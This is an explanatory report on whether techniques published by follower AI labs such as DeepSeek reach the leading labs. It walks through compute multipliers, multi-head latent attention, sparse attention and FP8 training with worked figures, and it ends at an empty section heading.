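# Does research published by follower AI labs flow back to the leaders?

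## What do follower labs publish, and why does it matter who reads it?

Large language models are the programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the most capable ones in late 2026, but publish little about how they train them. Among the companies that trail them, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team, all Chinese, have released long technical reports, working code and the trained models. Meta did much the same with its Llama models.

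Startups and universities obviously benefit from the reports that follower labs publish, but engineers at Anthropic or OpenAI can download them too. If those engineers use the methods, a discovery at a trailing company helps the leading labs advance as well as those behind them. If they don't need the methods, because they found the same things earlier or found better ones, then published research is a poor guide to how the best models work.

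### How developers build a model

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. The model computes a probability for every token that might come next, then the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nearly all current models do this with a transformer, a neural network made of a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from earlier tokens with the current one, and a second block of arithmetic transforms the result. The network multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called parameters, or weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026).

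Training sets those numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the network and keeps adjusting the weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a task such as a mathematics problem, a checker scores the attempts, and the training program makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, companies mainly scaled up pretraining until 2023, then turned in 2024 to reinforcement learning that trains a model to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has inside knowledge but is also an interested party.

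The usual measure of a training run is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. For pretraining there is a rule of thumb, which Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, apply to hundreds of models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is made up of roughly two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for each parameter and token to make the prediction, and four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

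DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on a given token, so 37 billion is the number that goes in the formula. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives the training text as 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or eleven times as many.

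The ratio is the same for chip time. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. The survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), in a later update, lists 30.84 million hours for Llama on the related H100. At $2 an hour, DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.576 million. That figure became famous, but it excludes all the earlier research and trial runs.

Running the finished model for users is called inference. It takes about a third of the arithmetic per token that training does, but a popular model runs around the clock, so the speed and memory use of inference matter a lot to the company that pays for it. Some of the best-known published methods, such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, mainly make inference cheaper.

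### Leaders and followers

In this report, a leader is a developer with one of the most capable models at a given time, and a follower is one whose best models trail the leaders', whatever its budget or country. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into a single index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in mid-November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behind them at 60 points. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the same two models top a separate index kept by the research group Epoch AI.

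How far the followers trail the leaders depends on how the gap is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it in days. Open-weight models are those whose developers release the learned parameters for download, usually without the training data. For each one, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score to when the open weights were released. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026. These figures probably understate the gap, since a company may have a better model in-house for months before selling it.

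The followers look further behind on other measures. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model matches the closed models of six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tasks. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October with harder and more private tests, the gap between the top model and the best from an open-weight developer grew from 3 points to 12, though the models themselves had not changed.

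Followers also differ widely in their resources. Meta was a rich one. In March 2024, while preparing Llama 3, it planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, as part of a fleet with the computing power of nearly 600,000 H100s (Meta, 2024). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the largest model was trained on at most 16,000. Amazon, whose Ergo is the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, is not short of chips either. Many of the Chinese developers are poorer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

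A developer can also trail the leaders in capability but be ahead in efficiency. DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed the other open models of its day, including Llama, with a training run one eleventh the size of Llama's. A developer can also trail overall but lead on a particular kind of task. In October's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader overall but had the top score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. "Follower" describes a company's overall rank, so a follower's engineers may still know something that the leaders' engineers do not.

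### What can pass from one developer to another

Published research carries several things at once, and they differ in how much they give away.

The most familiar thing follower labs publish is the written recipe. DeepSeek's report on V3 sets out the equations of the network, the arrangement of its 2,048-chip cluster, the number formats, the training settings and a set of experiments that isolate what particular components contribute. It explains, for instance, that the team increased the length of text the model can handle in two steps, to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. Such recipes tend to say little about training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Fuller disclosure comes mostly from research groups that are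 not competing for first place; Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, points to the reports on the Pythia and Olmo models.

Published code saves readers from having to write working software from a description. A Swiss public consortium, which Mozilla holds up as an example, released its training code along with the weights and data, so another team can rerun the procedure without guessing at steps that a paper skips.

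Weights are the trained model itself. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it promised to release the full weights, which would let other organisations host and modify the model (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). A rival's engineers can also use weights to check part of the developer's written account of how the model was built. Amodei observes that outsiders can verify the size of DeepSeek's model but not the number of tokens used to train it.

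Even without details, proof that something works can be useful to other labs. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first did. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1, the first reasoning model, yet several other developers had reasoning models of their own within months. Followers can provide this kind of proof to leaders too. DeepSeek's report describes V3 as the first demonstration that an extremely large model could be trained with 8-bit numbers, which take less computation to process but are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones. As Epoch AI points out, a company about to spend far more on a training run has good reason to stay with methods it trusts. For such a company, knowing that a risky method worked in a full-scale run may be more useful than knowing the details.

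This last channel is also the hardest to trace. If a lab publishes a model's weights, anyone can see whether the model uses a rival's architecture, but an engineer who hears that something is possible and then builds a private version of it leaves no citation.

### The compute multiplier

Researchers measure a method's value by how much compute it saves. Its compute multiplier is how many times as much compute the older method would need for the same result. In Amodei's example, a model that solves 40% of some set of coding tasks costs $10 million to train. With a 2x multiplier, the same result would cost $5 million. Amodei says every frontier company regularly finds such multipliers, including many small ones (about 1.2x), some medium ones (about 2x) and, occasionally, a very large one (about 10x).

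Multipliers compound, at least when the methods don't interfere with each other. Four small (1.2x) methods together give slightly more than one medium (2x) method, and about thirteen equal a large (10x) one. Multipliers can also be converted into time. Amodei guessed that new ideas were cutting the compute needed for a given result about fourfold a year. If that is roughly right, being the only lab with a 1.2x method is worth about seven weeks of ordinary progress, a 2x method six months, and a 10x method about twenty months. Seven weeks is less time than many companies take to train a model, while twenty months covers several generations of models, so how much it matters who reads about a method depends heavily on the method's size.

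According to Amodei, companies respond to efficiency gains by spending as much as before, or more, to get a better model. A leader that adopts a follower's efficiency trick should therefore end up with a stronger model rather than lower costs.

### Two pictures of the frontier

There are two views of where the best models come from. In the first, papers, code, job changes and gossip spread each good idea until every serious developer has it. In the second, each leader builds on private methods and data that its rivals don't have. Mertens and colleagues frame their study around the same contrast, between openly shared progress and a proprietary "secret sauce", and add scale as a third explanation that could make both matter less.

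A line of arithmetic holds the pieces together. Let effective compute be the amount that the old methods would have needed to produce a given model. Then:

effective compute = training compute × shared multiplier × private multiplier

The shared multiplier cancels out of any comparison between two developers. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's training compute and neither has private methods, so the leader is ahead by a factor of ten. The follower then discovers a method that doubles its effective compute. If it keeps the method private, the lead drops to a factor of five. If it publishes the method and the leader adopts it, the lead returns to ten. But suppose the leader had already been using the same method privately. Then its lead was originally twenty, and the follower's discovery reduces it to ten. An outsider who sees only the final factor of ten can't tell whether the leader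 learned from the follower or the follower caught up with the leader.

The two pictures differ on how far one developer can pull ahead. In a shared pool, a developer can get ahead only through more compute, better execution and a head start. That lead can still be large, because companies in the pool share methods but not chips. A company that learns of a method today must also train a new model with it, which Epoch AI estimates takes perhaps three months. On a ladder of private leads, the gap has no such limit. If one of two companies with identical chips finds an extra 2x every year and keeps it private, its advantage is eightfold after three years. The gap could grow even faster if better models speed up the search for the next method. Amodei raises that possibility for countries, writing that a temporary lead might become a durable one.

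They also differ on how smooth progress will be. A pool gathers many small improvements from many places, so the field should advance steadily and its members more or less together. With private leads, one company can jump ahead while the rest stand still. Smooth progress is weak evidence for the pool, though, because a company that makes a series of private 1.2x improvements will also look smooth from outside, and a published 10x method would make every company jump ahead at once.

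The flow may also be unequal. Leaders that read everything and publish little could use the shared research while keeping most of their own methods private. Each method a follower published would then multiply both groups' progress equally, leaving the relative gap between them unchanged, while the leaders' private methods would still count fully toward their lead.

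## How does multi-head latent attention cut the memory a model needs?

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in 2024 and kept it in V3. The method reduces how much a model stores about the text it has already processed. In each layer, V3 keeps two short vectors per token, while a standard model of the same shape would keep 256. The same chips can therefore serve more users or handle longer texts.

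### Queries, keys and values

In each layer of a transformer, every token has a vector, a list of numbers that represents it (7,168 numbers in V3). Attention multiplies this vector, h, by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value:

q = W_Q h,  k = W_K h,  v = W_V h

To process token t, the model takes the dot product of its query with its own key and the key of every earlier token. That is, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

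output_t = Σ_j a_tj v_j,  where a_tj = softmax_j (q_t · k_j / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. When the model processes a pronoun, for instance, the noun it refers to may get a large weight, so that noun's value vector makes up much of the output.

A layer runs many of these calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. V3 has 128 heads per layer, with 128 numbers per head. The model joins the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by one more matrix, W_O. This standard design is called multi-head attention.

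### Why the cache is a problem

To generate each new token, a model uses the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. These don't change, so the software keeps them in the chip's memory instead of recomputing them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every token.

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, explain that the cache saves a lot of arithmetic but makes memory the bottleneck. For each new token, the chip has to read the whole cache, and it does very little arithmetic with each number it reads. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, worked out how bad the imbalance is. If a model with vectors of d numbers writes n tokens for each of b users at once, the ratio of memory access to arithmetic is roughly

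n/d + 1/b

Chips can do perhaps a hundred times as much arithmetic as memory access, so this ratio needs to be far below one. The 1/b term comes from reading the model's weights, and it shrinks as the company serves more users together because the chip reads the weights once for all of them. The n/d term comes from the KV cache, and adding users doesn't reduce it because each user has a different text.

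The cache also takes up memory. According to *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025), a large cache limits how many users fit in a batch, which leaves the hardware underused in the rest of the network too. This affects training as well as serving, because in reinforcement learning the model generates many long attempts.

### Google's earlier remedies

Shazeer, who was at Google, proposed multi-query attention, in which each head keeps its own queries but all the heads share one set of keys and values. This shrinks the cache by a factor equal to the number of heads. On a translation model with eight heads, the time to generate a token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8, while the quality score (BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations) fell from 26.7 to 26.5. A model with one ordinary head, which needs a cache of the same size, scored 25.8, so most of the benefit of having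 many heads evidently comes from the separate queries.

Four years later, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, also at Google, reported in *GQA* (2023) that training models from scratch with multi-query attention was unstable, and that the resulting models broke down when fine-tuned on long inputs. They proposed grouped-query attention (GQA), which divides the query heads into groups and gives each group its own key and value head. They converted an existing model by averaging the key and value heads within each group, then trained it for another 5% of its original steps. With full multi-head attention, the model averaged 47.2 on seven language tasks and took 1.51 seconds per sample. With eight groups, it averaged 47.1 and took 0.28 seconds. Multi-query attention was only slightly faster, at 0.24 seconds, and averaged 46.6.

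Ainslie and colleagues add that Markus Rabe independently developed GQA and published code for it, so a company that uses the method may not have learned it from their paper.

Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-72B, the large models that Meta and Alibaba released in 2024, both use GQA. GQA passed from a company that is now a leader to the followers. DeepSeek started from the same published work.

### How MLA works

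GQA saves memory by making heads share keys and values, which leaves less variety among them. MLA gives every head its own keys and values but stores only a compressed version of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* sets out the equations. First, a matrix squeezes the token's 7,168 numbers down to a latent vector of 512:

c_t = W_DKV h_t  (the down-projection)

Two more matrices expand the latent vector into keys and values for all 128 heads, 16,384 numbers each:

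k_t = W_UK c_t,  v_t = W_UV c_t  (the up-projections)

These matrices are learned along with the model's other weights, so the compression adapts to the information the heads use. The cache stores only c_t.

It looks as if the chip would now have to rebuild the keys and values of every earlier token each time it writes a new one. A piece of algebra, which Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Economical Inference*, lay out, avoids this. For a single head, the score between the current token t and an earlier token j is

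q_tᵀ k_j = q_tᵀ (W_UK c_j) = (W_UKᵀ q_t)ᵀ c_j

The bracket on the right depends only on the current token. The chip can transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored latent vectors, without ever rebuilding a key. The same regrouping works for the values:

Σ_j a_tj (W_UV c_j) = W_UV (Σ_j a_tj c_j)

The chip averages the latent vectors first, then expands the result once. *LIMINAL* (2025), an analysis of generation speed, notes that engineers can also fold the two up-projections into the neighbouring matrices that produce the queries and the output.

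Word order gets in the way of this trick. Many models, V3 among them, record it with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on how far apart the two tokens are. If V3 rotated its rebuilt keys, the score would become

q_tᵀ R_(j−t) W_UK c_j

where R_(j−t) is the rotation for that distance. It sits between the query and W_UK, and it is different for every distance, so no single merged matrix can do the job. In a text of 128,000 tokens there could be 128,000 different ones.

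DeepSeek's solution was to leave position out of the compressed part and give it a small key of its own:

k_t^R = RoPE(W_KR h_t)

This key has 64 numbers, and all the heads share it. Each head's full key is its own 128 numbers followed by these 64. Its score is the sum of a content part and a position part, divided by √(128 + 64). The cache therefore holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer.

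When the chip uses the merged form, all 128 heads read the same 576 numbers. This is Shazeer's multi-query attention with a much wider shared entry, and DeepSeek calls it the multi-query mode of MLA. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a later model, the V3.1 model used this mode when it generated text, but rebuilt the separate keys and values in training and when reading a prompt. DeepSeek's best-known architectural idea thus contains a design that Google published five years earlier.

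### The saving in numbers

For ordinary attention with 16-bit numbers, *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives the size of the cache as

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × 2

The first 2 counts keys and values, and the last 2 is the bytes used to store each number. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, which gives 516,096 bytes. For V3, the calculation is 61 layers × 576 numbers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes. Zhao and colleagues report the same per-token totals for the three real models below. The last column multiplies these totals by 131,072, the exact number of tokens in a "128K" context, and the bottom row shows what V3 would need with standard multi-head attention.

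| Model | Numbers stored per layer | Layers | Cache per token | Cache for 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (MLA) | 576 | 61 | 70 KB | 9.2 GB |
| Qwen2.5-72B (GQA) | 2,048 | 80 | 328 KB | 42.9 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B (GQA) | 2,048 | 126 | 516 KB | 67.6 GB |
| V3 with standard attention (hypothetical) | 32,768 | 61 | 4.0 MB | 524 GB |

An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB of memory. The cache for one Llama user with a full context would take up most of that, while the caches for eight V3 users would fit on the same chip (both models need more chips for their weights). MLA accounts for only part of this sevenfold difference. Layer for layer, it stores 3.6 times less than GQA with eight key-value heads, and the rest comes from V3 having about half as many layers as Llama. DeepSeek's claim that V2's cache was 93.3% smaller than that of its earlier 67-billion-parameter model also can't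 be credited to MLA alone, since the two models differ in other ways.

A smaller cache is only useful if the model still performs as well. The V3 report describes MLA's performance as comparable to standard multi-head attention's, and Ji and colleagues call it superior. But most rivals were using GQA, and Meng, Yao and Zhang (2025) observed in *TransMLA* that DeepSeek had published no experiment comparing MLA directly with GQA. Engineers at other companies could see from DeepSeek's papers that MLA works in a very large model, but they would have had to run tests to find out whether it was worth switching from GQA.

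### What MLA costs

MLA saves memory by doing more arithmetic. In multi-query mode, each head multiplies 576 numbers for each earlier token to get a score and another 512 to average the latent vectors. With separate keys and values, it would multiply 192 and 128, so multi-query mode takes 3.4 times as many multiplications. The extra arithmetic is often worthwhile while the model is generating text, because the chip would otherwise be waiting for data from memory. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* reports that MLA makes fuller use of the chip's arithmetic units during generation. With a long prompt, the chip processes many tokens at once and arithmetic is already the bottleneck, so the model switches to separate keys and values.

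Engineers therefore have to write and tune two versions of the same layer. They may also have to rethink how they divide the model among chips. Ainslie and colleagues point out that when a company spreads a model's heads over several chips, multi-query attention requires each chip to keep a copy of the one shared key and value head. MLA in multi-query mode has the same drawback, and GQA largely avoids it. Even after this work, attention can still be slow. Zhao and colleagues write that MLA computations typically take up most of the running time when contexts are long.

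MLA also helps more on chips that can do more arithmetic for each byte they read. A company with different chips, or with software already tuned for GQA, might understand MLA and still decide against it.

### Converting existing models

A developer can try MLA without training a new model from scratch. Meng and colleagues proved that MLA can reproduce any GQA layer with the same amount of cache, while GQA can't reproduce every MLA layer. In GQA, several query heads use identical copies of one key. Copying the key is equivalent to copying blocks of the matrix that produces it, and a matrix with repeated blocks can be split exactly into the product of two thinner matrices, which serve as the down-projection and up-projection that MLA uses. Further training can then make the copies differ, which GQA doesn't allow. The proof leaves out rotary position embeddings, so it covers a simplified version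 of MLA.

They tried this on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The conversion increased the smaller model from 7.6 to 7.7 billion parameters. After the same fine-tuning, the converted models fitted the training data better than the originals and were more accurate, especially in mathematics and coding. The extra parameters explain little of this improvement. When the team added them without splitting the matrix, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose only from 81.96% to 82.11%. They had not yet worked out why the splitting matters. This conversion saves no memory, because it leaves the cache the same size.

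To shrink the cache, Ji and colleagues removed the rotation from most of the numbers in each query and key, keeping it where it contributed most to the attention scores. They then compressed the remaining key and value matrices together and retrained the model briefly. Retraining Meta's Llama 2 7B took 6 billion tokens, 0.3% of the original training data. Its average score on six reasoning tests fell from 60.2 to 59.5 with a cache 68.75% smaller, and to 59.0 with a cache 87.5% smaller. The smallest model they tried, with 135 million parameters, lost more than three points with the 87.5% reduction.

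The headline result is a 92.19% smaller cache with a 0.5% drop on LongBench, a test of long texts. That matches a 68.75% cut followed by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, so MLA accounts for only part of the reduction. Llama 2 7B is also a favourable case, because it used full multi-head attention and so had a large cache to shrink. Still, these experiments show that a company with a finished model can get a first impression of MLA for a tiny fraction of the cost of training a new one.

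### Reading only part of the text

MLA makes each entry in the cache smaller, but the model still has to compare every new token with every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, introduced in V3.2, limits each token to 2,048 earlier ones, or one in 64 at the end of a 128K context.

A small extra network called the lightning indexer makes the choice. For the current token t and each earlier token s, it computes

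I_ts = Σ_j w_tj · ReLU(q_tj · k_s)

The sum runs over the indexer's own heads, the w's are weights that depend on the current token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The model then runs ordinary MLA on the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, so the main attention's computation grows with L × 2,048. The indexer still scores the whole text, but this takes little compute because it uses few heads and 8-bit numbers.

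DeepSeek added sparse attention to a finished model in two steps. For the first 2.1 billion tokens, it froze everything but the indexer and trained that to predict where full attention put its weight. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens, about 6% of the number used to pretrain V3. DeepSeek compared the result with the original model and found no substantial loss on short or long texts. Outsiders' tests gave similar results. On a long-context reasoning test from Artificial Analysis, for example, the sparse model scored four points higher. The extra training may have helped, so this is better evidence that sparse attention does little harm than that it improves a model.

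Sparse attention reduces arithmetic and memory reads, but it doesn't shrink the cache. Any earlier token might be among the top 2,048 at the next step, so the chip has to keep every token's cache entry, along with the indexer's keys.

### Compressing the text itself

With V4, DeepSeek reduced the number of entries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of layer, which alternate through most of the network. In compressed sparse attention, the model merges the entries of neighbouring tokens into one, using a weighted average with learned weights. This cuts the number of entries fourfold, according to Hugging Face's guide to the model, *DeepSeek-V4*. An indexer like V3.2's then selects which merged entries to read. In heavily compressed attention, the model merges far more tokens into each entry (128, according to the developers of the serving software vLLM) and reads all the entries. For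 a million-token text, the first kind of layer has about 250,000 entries and the second has fewer than 8,000.

Both kinds also keep a short window of recent tokens uncompressed, since nearby words tend to matter most. V4 cuts memory by another factor of two by using the same vector as both key and value.

DeepSeek estimates that, at a context of a million tokens, the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache. For the smaller V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. The cache is about 2% of the size it would be with a common form of GQA that has eight key-value heads. The arithmetic figure for V4-Pro understates the improvement in attention, because the model also uses more parameters per token than V3.2. Sebastian Raschka points out a drawback, which is that the model has older text only in compressed form, while V3.2 could go back to any individual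 token it selected.

Other researchers soon worked on the indexer, the part of sparse attention that still needed a lot of computation. *IndexCache* (March 2026) reports that running an indexer in every layer takes a significant share of the computation for attention on long texts, and proposes that layers share selections. *ADIndex* (2026) addresses the same problem. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) cites *IndexCache* among the earlier work showing that layers can share, and takes the idea further. Some of the model's layers reuse an earlier layer's cache as well as its selections. In the second half of the network, one indexer scans the whole text for candidates, and later indexers search only those. Within a year, publishing had brought DeepSeek useful ideas from other researchers.

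Together with 4-bit storage, these changes cut the part of the cache that grows with the text to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's figure and one seventy-ninth of V3's. A million tokens take 0.9 GB, while V3 needs ten times as much for 128K tokens. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash also performs better than V4-Flash, but it has nearly twice as many parameters and had more training data, so the comparison can't show whether the extra compression alone did any harm.

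## How did DeepSeek train a large model with 8-bit numbers?

Multi-head latent attention mainly makes a finished model cheaper to run. To make training cheaper, DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. It then published the method, the tests behind it and some of the code. Nvidia, which makes the chips, later trained its own model with much the same method.

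### Floating-point numbers

Computers usually store a neural network's numbers in floating-point formats, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent (roughly how large the number is) and the rest hold the mantissa (its digits). Most bit patterns stand for

± 2^(e − bias) × (1 + f / 2^m)

where e and f are the whole numbers in the exponent and mantissa fields, m is the number of mantissa bits, and the bias is a fixed offset that allows negative powers of two. The 8-bit format E4M3 has four exponent bits, three mantissa bits and a bias of 7. With e = 8 and f = 5, it gives 2 × (1 + 5/8) = 3.25. The next number up is 3.5, so the chip has to round 3.3 to 3.25.

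| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest number | Smallest above zero | Step just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.0000001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.008 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.000015 | 0.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, is FP32 with most of the mantissa cut off, so it covers the same wide range in coarser steps. Eight bits are too few for that range, so *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) defines two 8-bit formats as compromises. It recommends E4M3 for weights and activations (the numbers passed between layers) and E5M2 for gradients, which are used to adjust the weights.

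An 8-bit number uses half as much memory and network capacity as a 16-bit one. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, chips can in theory also multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast.

### How small numbers can ruin training

A number above the format's maximum overflows, and the software must either clamp it to the maximum or let it become an invalid value that can spread through the network. A number too small for the format underflows to zero, and the model learns nothing from a gradient of zero. Rounding in E4M3 can also change numbers within the range by up to 6%.

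The standard remedy for overflow and underflow is to rescale a whole tensor (an array of numbers, such as all the activations entering a layer) so that its largest entry just fits:

scale = largest absolute value / 448
stored value = round(original value / scale)

A single outlier then sets the scale for every other entry. Suppose a tensor contains one entry of 448 and many tiny ones, including the four below. The scale is 1, and the tiny entries fall where E4M3 values are about 0.002 apart. If the four have their own scale, 0.0080/448, they use the format's full range.

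| Original value | After sharing a scale with the outlier | After using a separate scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 0.0012 | 0.0020 | 0.0011 |
| 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 0.0031 |
| 0.0080 | 0.0078 | 0.0080 |

This outlier is extreme, at 56,000 times the largest of the four. E4M3 keeps its full precision for any number that is at least about 1/29,000 of the largest in its group. The 4-bit format has a much narrower range, and anything below 1/24 of the largest number becomes zero.

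### The V3 recipe

DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale. For activations, a group is a tile of 128 numbers from a single token, so the 7,168 numbers in a token's vector have 56 scales. An outlier can distort at most the other 127 numbers in its tile, whereas with one scale for a whole 4,096-token training text, it could distort 29 million. For weights, a group is a block of 128 × 128 numbers. The software computes each scale from the current numbers, whereas some earlier systems inferred it from the largest values in previous training steps.

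Square blocks would have been simpler for activations too. Training runs forward through the network to make a prediction, then backward to work out the gradients, and the backward pass uses the same matrices turned on their side. Each 1 × 128 tile then has to become a 128 × 1 tile with new scales, while a square block can stay as it is. DeepSeek tried square blocks in the calculation that passes gradients back from layer to layer, and a 16-billion-parameter model diverged (its training broke down) in a run of about 300 billion tokens. The team suspects that gradients differ too much between tokens for 128 of them to share a scale. Rivals couldn't have learned about this failed experiment from V3's weights alone.

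Smaller groups also contain a narrower range of values, so DeepSeek could use E4M3 for gradients as well. E4M3 has one more mantissa bit than E5M2, the format recommended for gradients.

The next problem was addition. Each entry in a layer's output is a sum of thousands of products. DeepSeek found that the H800's Tensor Cores, the units that multiply matrices, keep only about 14 bits of the running sum when they work with FP8. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, the largest relative error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore split the sum into groups g of 128 products:

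output = Σ_g s_g t_g (Σ_(i in g) a_i w_i)

Here a_i and w_i are the 8-bit activations and weights, and s_g and t_g are their scales. The Tensor Cores compute the inner sum. The chip's general-purpose units, called CUDA cores, then multiply it by the two scales and add the result to a running total in FP32. The partial sums have to leave the Tensor Cores for scaling anyway, so moving them once fixes both problems. This adds little time, because one group of threads can move its sums while another keeps multiplying.

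DeepSeek kept 16- or 32-bit numbers in the parts of the model where errors do the most harm or where 8 bits would save little. These include the embedding (which turns tokens into vectors), the output layer, normalisation, attention, and the gate that chooses experts. DeepSeek also kept the master copy of the weights in higher precision. A training step changes a weight only slightly, and neighbouring E4M3 numbers are mostly 6% to 12% apart, so an 8-bit weight would often round back to its old value.

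DeepSeek also used FP8 to store activations for the backward pass and to send activations to experts on other chips. The experts' results came back in BF16.

### Does it harm the model?

DeepSeek trained two pairs of models, using FP8 for one model in each pair and BF16 for the other. The smaller pair had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the larger had about 230 billion and trained on roughly 0.9 trillion. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and in both pairs the FP8 model's loss differed from the BF16 model's by less than 0.25%. DeepSeek considers this within the normal randomness of training.

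This is good evidence for runs of about a trillion tokens, but V3 was trained on 11 to 16 times as many. Zhao and colleagues explain that repeating such tests at full size would have cost too much, so DeepSeek went from the smaller tests to a single complete run. That run had no unrecoverable loss spikes, and the finished model performed well. But DeepSeek didn't train an otherwise identical 16-bit model for comparison, so nobody can say exactly how much quality V3 lost to FP8, if any.

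### What the training run cost

DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours for training, of which 2.664 million went to pretraining, 119,000 to extending the context and 5,000 to post-training. Each trillion tokens of pretraining took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on the 2,048-chip cluster. The $5.576 million figure is what the full 2.788 million chip-hours would cost at an assumed rental price, and it excludes the earlier trial runs.

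A model the size of the one in DeepSeek's larger FP8 test activates about 21 billion parameters per token, so the two runs in that test took about 2.3 × 10²³ operations. That test alone used 7% as much compute as V3's pretraining.

The rule of thumb for training compute put V3's pretraining at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 222 billion per token. Zhao and colleagues give about 250 billion per token, which works out to 3.7 × 10²⁴ in total. Their figure is higher because the rule ignores the comparisons between tokens in attention.

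FP8 accounts for only part of V3's low cost. At best, 8-bit numbers halve the time for multiplication and the volume of data the chips move, and part of the work stays in 16 bits. The same run in BF16 would therefore probably have cost no more than $11 million. FP8 cuts chip time by a factor of less than 2, which is still large in a field where many improvements are about 1.2x. But it can't explain why V3 needed only one eleventh as many operations as Llama 3.1 405B, because it makes each operation faster without reducing their number.

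### What DeepSeek built on

Much of the method came from American companies. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia's Transformer Engine, a software library, supported FP8 training before V3. Microsoft had also published its own method in *FP8-LM* (2023). *FP8-LM* describes the limited range and coarse rounding of 8-bit numbers as the main obstacles to training large models with them. The V3 report cites that paper among its inspirations.

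Giving small groups of numbers their own scales wasn't new either. In 2023, a working group of the Open Compute Project, an industry body that sets hardware standards, specified "microscaling" formats in which every 32 numbers share a scale. DeepSeek describes its approach as highly consistent with these formats.

DeepSeek made 8-bit training work in a very large model on existing chips, and explained how it did so. According to Zhao and colleagues, no open large model had used FP8 for training before V3, though a closed developer could have done it earlier without announcing it. DeepSeek also released DeepGEMM, its code for multiplying matrices with fine-grained scales, which spares other teams some of the hardest programming.

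### Requests to chip designers

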